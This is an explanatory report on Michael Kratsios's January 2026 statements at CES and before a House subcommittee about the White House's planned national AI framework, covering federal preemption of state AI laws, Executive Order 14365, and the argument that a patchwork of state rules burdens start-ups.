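# What Michael Kratsios said in January 2026 about the coming White House national AI framework

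## The planned national AI framework and the order behind it

The national AI framework is a set of recommendations for a federal law on artificial intelligence, and it binds nobody unless Congress turns it into a statute. Its central idea is that one national policy should replace many state AI laws. President Donald Trump commissioned the framework in Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 (the "December order"), and assigned the drafting to two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks. The Trump administration promised the framework to Congress at the start of 2026 and published it on March 20. Kratsios spoke about the work twice in January 2026, at a trade show in Las Vegas and before a House subcommittee.

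### Kratsios and his office

Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Congress created the office in 1976 to give the president scientific and technological analysis (Blevins, 2023, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*). The director also coordinates science policy across the executive branch and helps the budget office set priorities for federal research, according to the White House's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* page. Kratsios can advise, draft and persuade on AI regulation, but he cannot issue binding rules for companies.

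The Senate confirmed Kratsios on March 25, 2025, by 74 votes to 25, as the White House announced in *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director* (2025). In Trump's first term he had been the US chief technology officer and acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for his January hearing. Sacks was special advisor for AI and crypto, a title the press usually shortened to "AI czar."

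### What preemption means

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it.

Suppose a state requires every company that offers a chatbot to file a yearly safety report with the state's attorney general. Congress then passes a statute that bars states from imposing reporting duties on AI developers. The state's law is still in the code, but a company that stops filing can cite the federal statute, and a state court has to side with the company.

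Lawyers call that express preemption, because the federal text states it. Preemption can also be implied. If Congress had written its own reporting scheme and not mentioned the states, the company could still argue that the scheme was so thorough that it left no room for state rules, that nobody could obey both laws at once, or that the state's duty obstructed what Congress wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sets out these categories and adds that judges treat the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone" in all of them. Courts have sometimes started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to override the states, but they have applied it inconsistently. Congress can also write a savings clause, which shields chosen kinds of state law. The carve-outs in the AI debate, which are the classes of state law that the framework would leave alone,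 would serve the same purpose.

Federal statutes that preempt state law already shape the rules for drugs, banking, air transport, car safety and tobacco. Supporters of broad preemption usually point to the cost of complying with many overlapping regimes and to the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can try out different policies, that state governments are closer to the people they govern, and that state courts compensate victims whom federal rules overlook. Both sides make much the same arguments about AI.

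A president cannot preempt state AI laws by executive order because neither the Constitution nor Congress has given him that power, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulation, but only within the authority a statute gives them, and no statute puts any agency in charge of AI as a whole. So only Congress can enact a general preemption of state AI laws. When Trump announced that an order was coming, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a fellow Republican, replied that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," though Congress in theory could, according to WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

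### Two failed attempts in Congress

The administration's allies had gone to Congress first. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing any law or regulation governing AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte explained in *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). It would not have replaced those state rules with federal ones.

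The Senate was handling the bill under a budget procedure that excludes provisions mainly about other matters, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional federal broadband funding. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted that version, but legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who worried that the pause would weaken state laws on children's online safety, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut it to five years and exempted some laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the deal fell apart during a 27-hour voting session. Blackburn then joined Democrats in an amendment to remove the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate adopted the amendment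 by 99 to 1. Kratsios and Sacks had both supported the pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

Trump signed the budget bill on July 4 without the moratorium, which had passed one chamber but never became law. No state was ever required to obey it. Hung (2026) wrote in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the provision "no longer carries legal force," which can give the impression that it once did.

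About three weeks later, on July 23, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a general statement of its AI policy. OSTP led the work, and McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, names Kratsios and Sacks as co-authors. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of it concerns subjects like data centers, research and exports, but a short passage deals with the states. In that passage, the administration said that AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but that Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The full text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one.

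The recommendations attached to that passage are for federal agencies and do not include a request for legislation. One is that agencies with AI-related grants consider a state's "regulatory climate" before paying out funds. Another is that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work. Stronger versions of both appeared in December.

In November 2025 Trump turned to Congress again, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of a "patchwork" of 50 state regimes (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). "Patchwork" has been the administration's standard term for differing state AI laws ever since. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the push to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as something it has to pass. Meta, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and the investment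 firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a preemptive federal standard. Some drafts went further than the summer's moratorium in one respect, because they would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

Members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted the provision. On December 2 Scalise conceded to reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, described both sides as "kind of dug in," according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the provision.

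### The December order

Trump signed the order nine days after Scalise's concession. Its opening section makes three complaints about state laws: 50 different regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some laws push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some reach beyond the state's borders. The only law it singles out is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. A draft that leaked in November also criticized California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety protocols. Bullock (2025) noticed in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the signed version omitted that reference.

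The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose access to some of their federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Kratsios and Sacks were to prepare a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy that preempts conflicting state laws, with carve-outs for a few subjects. Unlike the other three measures, the recommendation had no deadline. Two shorter sections told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban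 on deceptive practices overrides state law.

The order's text does not make clear which state laws are "onerous". A law qualifies if it conflicts with the order's policy, which is a single sentence about sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Trump gave the Commerce Department slightly firmer guidance on two kinds of law that it had to identify: those that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The department had wide discretion over which other laws to identify.

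The order's tools are also weaker than its tone suggests. The task force can only ask judges to strike a law down, and Trump suggested arguing, among other grounds, that some state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought this argument unlikely to succeed against the best-known state AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses over outsiders, and even advocates of preemption mostly accept that the AI laws they dislike don't do this. Those advocates prefer a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which a court can strike down a law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. To win on that ground, the Justice Department would have to persuade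 a court to reweigh costs and benefits that a state legislature had already weighed. Bullock acknowledged that the task force might win against some particular law.

Bullock judged the funding section the part of the order most likely to change what states do. It covers the "non-deployment" funds in the $42.45 billion broadband program known as BEAD, meaning money that states planned to spend on something other than building networks. Bullock said these funds could exceed $21 billion. He expected the effect to vary by state, since California and New York can afford to forgo the grants, while smaller rural states may not want to risk them.

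The order's lawsuits and funding limits do not preempt state AI laws. Every state AI law that was enforceable on December 10 was still enforceable on December 12. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act became law that same month, and California's rules on automated decision-making took effect on January 1, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. Some news coverage got this wrong, including MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, which reported in January that the order had "blocked state AI legislation." In the order, Trump presented the lawsuits and funding limits as stopgaps until a national standard exists, and he asked for a legislative recommendation because the standard has to come from Congress.

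Bullock observed that advocates of preemption had begun saying "federal framework" because the public likes the idea of a federal AI policy much better than that of stopping states from having one. He thought the order was mainly meant to remove unwelcome state laws, and secondarily to create federal policy. Most of the order's text seems to fit that reading. But the opening section also commits the future framework to protecting children, preventing censorship, respecting copyright and safeguarding communities, which would be difficult to do by removing state laws alone. At the end of the year, nobody outside the administration could tell how much federal regulation the framework would contain.

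Kratsios first discussed the framework publicly in 2026 on January 7, at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. He spoke for half an hour with Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the trade association behind the show, in a session listed as *America's AI Future*. Two days later the Justice Department set up its task force. On January 14 Kratsios testified as the only witness before the House Science Committee's Research and Technology Subcommittee. It was his first appearance before Congress since Trump had signed the order, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. The hearing was officially about the AI Action Plan, but members of both parties wanted to know what he and Sacks would send them.

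## What Kratsios said, what he withheld, and who was drafting

### January 7: the interview at CES

Kratsios's only commitment in Las Vegas that went beyond the December order was that the administration would deliver the framework to Congress "this year." MeriTalk quoted him as hoping for a "pro-innovation" framework that also "looks out for America's youth and children." He added that he was working closely with Sacks and that the framework would support the AI Action Plan's priorities.

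Only part of the coverage mentions that commitment. Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reported his argument that differing state laws cost start-ups the most because they have no in-house lawyers, and Washington AI Network's *U.S. Government Takes Center Stage at CES 2026* (2026) gave a similar account. Neither mentions a framework. The commitment appears in MeriTalk's report and in WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*, which quotes the words "this year". There is little reason to doubt it, since Trump had already ordered the work and Kratsios said again a week later that he was doing it.

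He was also speaking to a sympathetic host, Kinsey Fabrizio, whose trade group, the Consumer Technology Association, has more than 1,200 member companies. In a statement for the January 14 hearing, the group urged Congress to "enshrine the national framework" and cited a recording of the CES session (Consumer Technology Association, 2026). None of the press reports of the session mentions a question about which state laws the framework would displace.

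Kratsios spent much of the half hour on other policies. He said that the government sometimes has to remove rules and "other times you have to write new rules," citing self-driving cars as an example. Two people could build an excellent one in a garage, he said, but they could not sell it until the government approved it. He wanted federal rules that allow more self-driving cars within two years. He also said that companies building data centers should supply their own electricity so they don't raise other customers' bills. In MeriTalk's account, he did not connect either point to the legislation he was drafting.

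### January 14: the statement and the answers

The Subcommittee on Research and Technology of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology opened its hearing at 10 a.m. in the Rayburn House Office Building, according to the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the hearing. The full committee's leaders, Republican Brian Babin and Democrat Zoe Lofgren, also took part, which may be why some reports name only the full committee.

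Kratsios's prepared text, the *Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology* (2026), does not mention the December order, preemption or state laws. It comes closest when it says that American innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty," which Congress and the executive branch "must work together to provide." Several reporters treated that line as his request for a national framework. Bloomberg Government's *AI Framework Should Be Priority for Congress, Trump Adviser Says* (2026) went a little further and attributed to him the view that Congress must step in to deliver the clarity, although he had given the job to both branches.

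Kratsios had already used the sentence word for word before a Senate panel on September 10, 2025, in his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2025). He explained it then by speaking of regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products under relaxed rules and official supervision, and of applying "interstate commerce principles" to prevent "balkanized rulemaking." He also mentioned protections for workers, families and children. In his written statement in January, he repeated the general request without the explanation, giving Congress less detail about the coming law than he had before Trump ordered him to draft one.

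Kratsios read the statement aloud almost unchanged, so everything he said about the order that day came in reply to members. The fullest record of those replies is Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), which Tech Policy Press published with light edits.

Obernolte began by saying that both the states and the federal government should have a "lane" in regulating AI, and he asked where the administration thought the boundary should be. Kratsios responded by arguing for having a boundary, saying that Trump had called for a national policy in July and that 50 sets of rules favor "deep-pocketed" technology companies over small ones. He listed the three subjects on which the order requires the drafters to leave state law alone. The drafters may also add "other topics," but he suggested none. He said he looked forward to working with Congress on "a viable solution" over the "next weeks and months."

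Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, pressed Kratsios on which state laws the administration would call "onerous." Kratsios replied that the secretary of commerce was responsible for that list. This was correct, but the order also requires the secretary to consult four White House officials, including Kratsios. When Beyer asked whether Kratsios would have any say in the criteria, Kratsios called it "a process to be determined."

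Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked what "truthful outputs" meant in the order's instructions to the Commerce Department, and whether the phrase covered only generative AI or also, for example, software that detects breast cancer. Kratsios referred her three times to a memo from the White House budget office and said he did not work on procurement guidance. Guidance on what federal agencies may buy does not determine which state laws the administration will oppose, so his replies did not answer her question.

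The Tech Policy Press transcript attributes to Obernolte an answer that Kratsios almost certainly gave. Mike Kennedy, a Republican from Utah, described his state's AI sandbox and asked how Washington could work with states like his. The reply was that a "sensible national policy framework" should encourage more states to do such things. Kennedy had put the question to Kratsios, the witness, and the speaker talks as one of the people creating the framework, in a phrase Kratsios used repeatedly that morning. Kratsios had also endorsed sandboxes when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about them in September, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. Tech Policy Press asks readers to consult the official audio before quoting from the transcript.

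The table sorts the main statements from both days by how much they revealed about the framework.

| Kind | Statement or open question | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the December order | Kratsios and Sacks are drafting the framework together | Both |
| Repeats the December order | The framework should protect innovation and children | CES |
| Repeats the December order | A patchwork of state rules hurts start-ups | Both |
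| Repeats the December order | Three kinds of state law should survive | Hearing |
| Adds to the order | Congress will receive the framework "this year" | CES |
| Adds to the order | The framework will support the AI Action Plan's priorities | CES |
| Adds to the order | The framework should encourage state sandboxes | Hearing |
| Policy not tied to the framework | Existing agencies should regulate AI sector by sector | Hearing |
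| Policy not tied to the framework | Misuse calls for accountability, not "blanket restrictions" | Hearing |
| Policy not tied to the framework | Regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good | Hearing |
| Policy not tied to the framework | Federal standards staff should develop ways to measure AI models | Hearing |
| Policy not tied to the framework | Data centers should supply their own power | CES |
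| Left unanswered | Scope: where does federal authority end and state authority begin? | Hearing (Obernolte) |
| Left unanswered | Date: in which month will the recommendation be ready? | Neither |
| Left unanswered | Criteria: what makes a state law "onerous"? | Hearing (Beyer) |
| Left unanswered | Meaning: what is a "truthful output"? | Hearing (Foushee) |
| Left unanswered | Duties: what must AI developers do to keep children safe? | Hearing (Whitesides) |

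Kratsios's statement about sectors is the hardest to interpret. David Rouzer, a North Carolina Republican, had asked whether the lack of federal preemption was the main hurdle to innovation. Kratsios said it was "certainly up there" and then turned to the sector-by-sector approach, which he called the most important part of a clear regulatory environment. Because the question was about preemption, his reply can reasonably be read as a hint about the framework. But he did not say that the framework would include that approach, and IAPP cautiously reported the remark as a sign that he could see a case for sector-specific rules.

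Roll Call noted that Kratsios did not say when the recommendations would be ready, and Whitford (2026), in *White House pledges to work with Congress on 'sensible' AI regulation*, found few details on scope or timing. The members were partly responsible for the missing date, since none of them asked for one. They also did not ask whether he and Sacks had a draft.

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked what responsibilities companies that develop and deploy AI should have for children's safety. Kratsios talked about AI literacy, the first lady's work, and identifying gaps in existing safeguards, but he didn't name any duty for companies. A week earlier, he had made children one of the framework's two aims.

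### The two drafters

Section 8(a) of the order assigns the drafting "jointly" to the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a post then held by Sacks, and the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, Kratsios, who also directs OSTP. The order, as published in the Federal Register, sets no procedure for settling disagreements between them and does not require them to consult Congress, the states or the public.

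Sacks had the larger role in the order as a whole. Agencies must consult both him and Kratsios on lawsuits against states and on the list of onerous laws. The order names Sacks, but not Kratsios, as a consultant on conditions for federal grants, a disclosure standard for AI models and the policy statement on deceptive practices. The House subcommittee wanted to know how these provisions fitted together, but it was questioning the drafter who had a role in fewer of them.

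Section 8(a) requires a "legislative recommendation." Kratsios told Obernolte that Trump had charged him and Sacks with working "to create legislation," which sounds like the text of a bill. Anyone who took him literally would have expected something longer and more exact than the four pages the White House eventually published.

Sacks was a venture capitalist who served as a special government employee, a status for temporary work. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) sets out the rules. Such an employee may work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, and a day counts if the person is paid for it or does more than trivial tasks. In exchange, the employee faces looser ethics rules and can keep earning money from private firms. Sacks could hold the post for more than a year because the 130 days need not be consecutive.

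By January, Kratsios's co-drafter, Sacks, had said more than he had about what the framework would cover. In December 2025 Sacks listed "four Cs": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. The order's opening section has the same four subjects, with "copyrights" in place of creators. Kratsios discussed child safety at both appearances, and his remarks about data centers and electricity bills relate to communities. In the published accounts, he does not mention copyright or censorship as parts of the framework.

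Kratsios and Sacks agreed closely on the case for preemption. At the signing ceremony, Sacks said state legislatures were considering over 1,000 AI bills and had already passed more than 100, with "50 states running in 50 different directions," Tech Policy Press reported. Kratsios made the same complaint in both January appearances.

Kratsios was friendly but unspecific with Congress. Beyer, who had worked on AI legislation with members of both parties, offered to help write a federal framework, calling this "a plea and an offer." Kratsios said he "would love that" and that the president had charged him with doing just that. He did not propose a meeting or invite Beyer to see a draft. IAPP observed that he encouraged lawmakers to work with the administration without saying what part they would play in writing the law.

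### How much a drafter's hint could promise

Kratsios could not make commitments for Sacks, and neither of them could do so for Trump. The order's closing provisions also preserve the budget office's usual role in legislative proposals, so at least one more office might have changed the text. Kratsios's wording left room for changes, since he spoke of a "hope" at CES and mostly of what legislation "should" do at the hearing.

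The order's history shows how much could change late in the process. The draft that leaked in November lacked the opening section's sentence on those four subjects. DLA Piper (2025) found that sentence to be one of the few clues to the framework's contents that the signed version added. Kratsios was drawing on it in January when he spoke of protecting children.

Officials can also describe a finished text loosely. At the signing, Sacks said that the order would not target state child safety laws. The National Education Policy Center published a commentary objecting that the exemption applies only to the recommendation to Congress. The order's wording supports this, since its sections on lawsuits and broadband money contain no exception for child safety. Sacks may have been describing how the administration intended to use its powers, but the order does not require the administration to use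 them that way. Kratsios was more careful on January 14, when he said that "any proposed legislation" should not preempt such laws, though IAPP reported this as a statement about the order itself.

The hints still had some value, depending on what supported them. When Kratsios said that the framework would spare certain state laws, he was repeating the president's written instruction that the recommendation "shall not" propose preempting them. That was good evidence, but anyone could have found it in the order. His sandbox answer had no such instruction to support it. It did match his September testimony to the Senate that the Action Plan "very definitively" promotes sandboxes, and a position an official has held for months is more likely to survive drafting than one he mentions once.

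His silences are harder to interpret. He testified 34 days after Trump signed the order, with the winter holidays in between, and he and Sacks may not have decided where federal authority should end. Or they may have decided and preferred not to start the argument early. Nothing in the hearing shows which explanation is right.

### Publication and Sacks's departure

Kratsios had said the framework would come "this year," and the White House published it ten weeks later, on March 20. It came 99 days after the order and made proposals in seven policy areas, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

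He was vaguer about timing in his next statement, an interview published on March 25 in Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026). He said the framework was still in "early innings" and described it as a catalyst for a policy push over the rest of the year. He wanted to finish "as expeditiously as possible." His January deadline was for sending recommendations to Congress, and he set none for a law.

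The next day Sacks said on Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported. He had gone on the program to discuss the framework, according to a Verge report reproduced in the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). An administration official confirmed the departure to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Sacks became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. He could still recommend policy on AI and other technologies there, but six days after publication, Kratsios was the only one of the two drafters who still held the post named in section 8(a).

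## Protecting innovation through a single national rule

When Kratsios called the framework "pro-innovation," he mostly meant getting American AI products to market quickly. MeriTalk reported that at CES he asked for regulation that lets AI technologies "actually thrive and commercialize." According to Broadband Breakfast, he said federal innovation policy supports research and removes regulatory obstacles that delay commercialization. A week later he told the House subcommittee that the administration was working to relieve innovators of "undue regulatory burdens."

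Much of this was deregulation, but he had also said at CES that some technologies need new rules. His example of the self-driving car shows the kind of rule he meant.

### The self-driving car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote many of the federal safety standards for cars decades ago, for vehicles with human drivers. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, explained the consequences in *Road Rules*, a speech he gave at CES on the same day as Kratsios's interview. The brake standard requires a foot control. Testers press the pedal with a set force and measure how the car performs, so a robotaxi without a pedal can't take the test, even if it stops quickly.

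Kratsios described the problem too broadly in his example of the garage-built car that needs government approval. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, and Morrison said that an automated vehicle that meets all of them can go on public roads. No federal standard covered how well the software drives. The garage builders would need special federal permission only if they left out something the standards require, such as a pedal. Kratsios may have meant that kind of car, since EVMagz reported that he predicted cars without steering wheels would be fully legal within one to two years.

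Special permission takes the form of an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Morrison told his CES audience that depending on a regulator's generosity "does not make for a great business model." Zoox, a robotaxi company backed by Amazon, received the first exemption for commercial service on July 30, 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). That exemption lasts two years.

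Rewriting the standard would make the exemption unnecessary. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles while keeping the required stopping distance, according to Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026). The proposal seems close to what Kratsios meant by writing new rules.

New rules can also add duties. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published in September, the US Department of Transportation promised the first federal standards for the competence of automated vehicles. Leaders of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told Axios that they didn't object to removing outdated requirements, but that NHTSA should set safety benchmarks for automated driving before changing the vehicle standards.

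The example of the car without a pedal doesn't apply well to AI policy in general. A federal rule blocks that car, so a new federal rule can open the market to it. But most AI software needs no federal approval before sale. Kratsios complained most about state laws, which a federal statute would preempt.

### The argument about start-ups

Kratsios's case for doing so was about small companies. He put it most fully in his reply to Obernolte, in Lima-Strong's transcript, and it has four steps:

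1. State AI laws differ from one another.
2. Complying with many different laws costs money.
3. Large companies can bear that cost, and start-ups cannot.
4. One national rule would therefore help small firms.

Kratsios cited his own experience working with start-ups in Silicon Valley as evidence. He did not name any company that had struggled with state AI laws or any law that had caused the trouble.

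### Counting the state laws

In January, Kratsios spoke of "50 different sets of AI rules" but did not say how many state laws there were. The administration relied on the figures Sacks gave at the signing: over 1,000 bills and more than 100 laws. The figure for bills also appears in the White House fact sheet that accompanied the December order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

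Those numbers are about right. An official of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks state bills, counted roughly 1,000 AI bills introduced in 2025 and about 100 enacted, according to PYMNTS (2025). MultiState, which tracks state legislation for clients, counted more in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, with 1,208 bills and 144 laws. The NYU Center on Technology Policy counted 159 laws, its director reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026).

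But most of these laws don't regulate AI companies. MultiState sorted its 144 laws by what they require:

| What the law does | Laws in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | Bans on distributing certain fake images |
| Places duties on private AI developers or deployers | 28 | California's SB 53 |
| Imposes no duties | 27 | A Mississippi task force to study AI |
| Places duties only on public bodies | 22 | California police must disclose AI-written reports |

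MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that its count includes study committees, money to attract AI investment, and regulatory sandboxes. So a state that opens a sandbox, as Kratsios wants more states to do, adds to the number that the administration's allies cite as a problem.

Narrower counts produce much smaller totals. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI. It found 210 in 2025, about 20 of which passed, according to *The State of State AI*. Even that category's boundaries are unclear, since the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 private-sector AI bills that year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

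### Do the laws differ?

The phrase "50 different sets" exaggerates the differences between state laws. In November 2025, MultiState listed 26 laws from that year that put duties on private developers or deployers. They came from 13 states, and eight of the laws were from California. Many apply to only one profession or one kind of product. An Oregon law, for example, bars anything other than a human from using certain nursing titles, which doesn't affect a start-up that makes accounting software.

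At the signing ceremony, Trump had described a heavier burden, saying that developers who needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states" could forget it, Tech Policy Press reported. According to MultiState's summaries, none of the 26 laws requires a company to get state approval before releasing an AI model. Most require disclosures or safeguards, or prohibit particular uses.

States that regulate the same thing often copy one another. Fourteen companion chatbot laws passed in the first half of 2026, and Babwah Brennen found that most built on laws California and New York had enacted the year before. Operators must warn users that the chatbot isn't human and address risks such as self-harm. The laws still differ in places. Bills with Republican support were more likely to include strict age checks and parental oversight. California's law exempts customer service bots, while Georgia's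 SB 540 covers chatbots embedded in other platforms "with no exemption," according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

State laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, follow a similar pattern. California requires developers of these models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has added yearly outside audits. A company can obey all three laws by reporting within 72 hours and paying for the audit. The laws don't contradict each other, but together they require more work than California's alone.

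The first step of Kratsios's argument is therefore true, but weaker than he made it sound. It became stronger during 2026, as states had enacted another 109 AI laws by July 1. However, only 29 states had passed any, down from 39 at the same point in 2025.

### What compliance costs

Complying with several laws surely costs more than complying with one, but it is harder to say how much more. The administration's December fact sheet promises to reduce "compliance costs and development burdens" without estimating either, and Kratsios gave no estimate in the published accounts of his January remarks.

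The number of state laws is a poor guide to the cost of complying with them. If ten states all require a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, the company writes one notice and shows it everywhere. The other nine laws add little cost beyond a lawyer's time to read them. But if an eleventh state requires age checks, the company has to build or buy a new system and decide whether to use it nationwide or only in that state. A useful estimate would start with one product, identify the laws that apply to it, and count only the cost each state adds.

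Legal advice is probably the cost that rises most reliably with the number of state laws, since someone has to read each law to find out whether it applies. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) told clients that multistate compliance was their "operating reality" and that they had to account for 50 regulatory frameworks. The firm has an interest in saying so because it sells that advice, but a start-up without its own lawyer would still have to buy it.

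This is the best part of Kratsios's case, because a cost that doesn't grow with the size of a business is hardest on the smallest ones. If keeping up with state AI laws cost every company $200,000 a year, a start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend a thousandth of one percent.

### Which companies the laws reach

State legislators know this too, and some have written their laws so that the largest duties don't apply to start-ups. The two best-known laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, are aimed at very large companies.

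SB 53's main duties fall on "large frontier developers." A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Companies that meet the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties. The Paypers reports the same $500 million revenue threshold for the safety frameworks and incident reports required by the RAISE Act.

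A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model is far below both thresholds. Kratsios's complaint that state rules favor "deep-pocketed" companies does not fit these two laws, because their burdens fall almost entirely on those companies.

It fits other state laws better. Legislators distinguish developers, who build AI systems, from deployers, who use them in their business. The largest group on MultiState's list is 15 narrow laws for deployers, many of which apply to a particular product or activity. Maine forbids any business to use a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless the business clearly discloses that it is not. Utah limits how mental health chatbots may use users' information and how they may advertise. Texas requires health practitioners who use AI to check its information before adding it to a patient's record. One of these laws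 could apply to a two-person company or a small clinic that has never trained a model.

Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump singled out in the December order, was potentially a much bigger burden for deployers because it covered AI used in important decisions about people across many industries. Colorado's legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, to consider concerns about its scope, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), and then scaled it back significantly. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure may have influenced what states enacted in 2026, so these changes don't clearly show that states correct their own mistakes. They do show that a state can lighten a law without Congress preempting it.

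### Would one national rule help small firms?

Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. If the trouble is that start-ups can't afford to comply, legislators could exempt them, as California and New York did in their frontier laws, and keep the duties on large companies. Preemption would relieve large companies too, which may explain why Meta, OpenAI and Alphabet wanted it even though Kratsios said the patchwork worked to their advantage.

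Kratsios could answer that exemptions would spare small firms the legal research only if they were similar in every state, and that a successful start-up will eventually outgrow them. A single federal statute would deal with both problems, but only if Congress wrote actual rules. In his letter for the January 14 hearing record, Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which favors limited government, accepted that differing state laws were a problem. But he warned that preempting them before Congress had set federal standards could remove existing obligations without replacing them. Companies would then save money mainly because nobody was regulating the conduct, rather than because they had one rule to follow instead of 50.

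A single rule can also favor the company that officials are working with when they write it. NHTSA plans oversight that will "evolve as Zoox's technology advances." Reason, a libertarian magazine, questioned how neutral the resulting standards would be toward Zoox's competitors. The agency told the magazine that its standards would be "technology neutral." Whether a national AI rule would help start-ups depends on details like these, which Kratsios did not provide in January.

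### Utah and the regulatory sandbox

He was more positive about states in his answer on Utah's AI sandbox. He wanted more states to create such programs so that innovators could "safely test and deploy their technologies."

In a sandbox, a regulator agrees to relax a rule for a limited time so that a company can test a product the rule forbids or may forbid. The regulator usually caps the number of users and requires some safeguards, and the company reports what happens. When the trial ends, the company has to comply with the rule in the ordinary way unless the regulator or the legislature has changed it. The company avoids risking the full penalty during the trial, and the state gets evidence about whether the rule makes sense.

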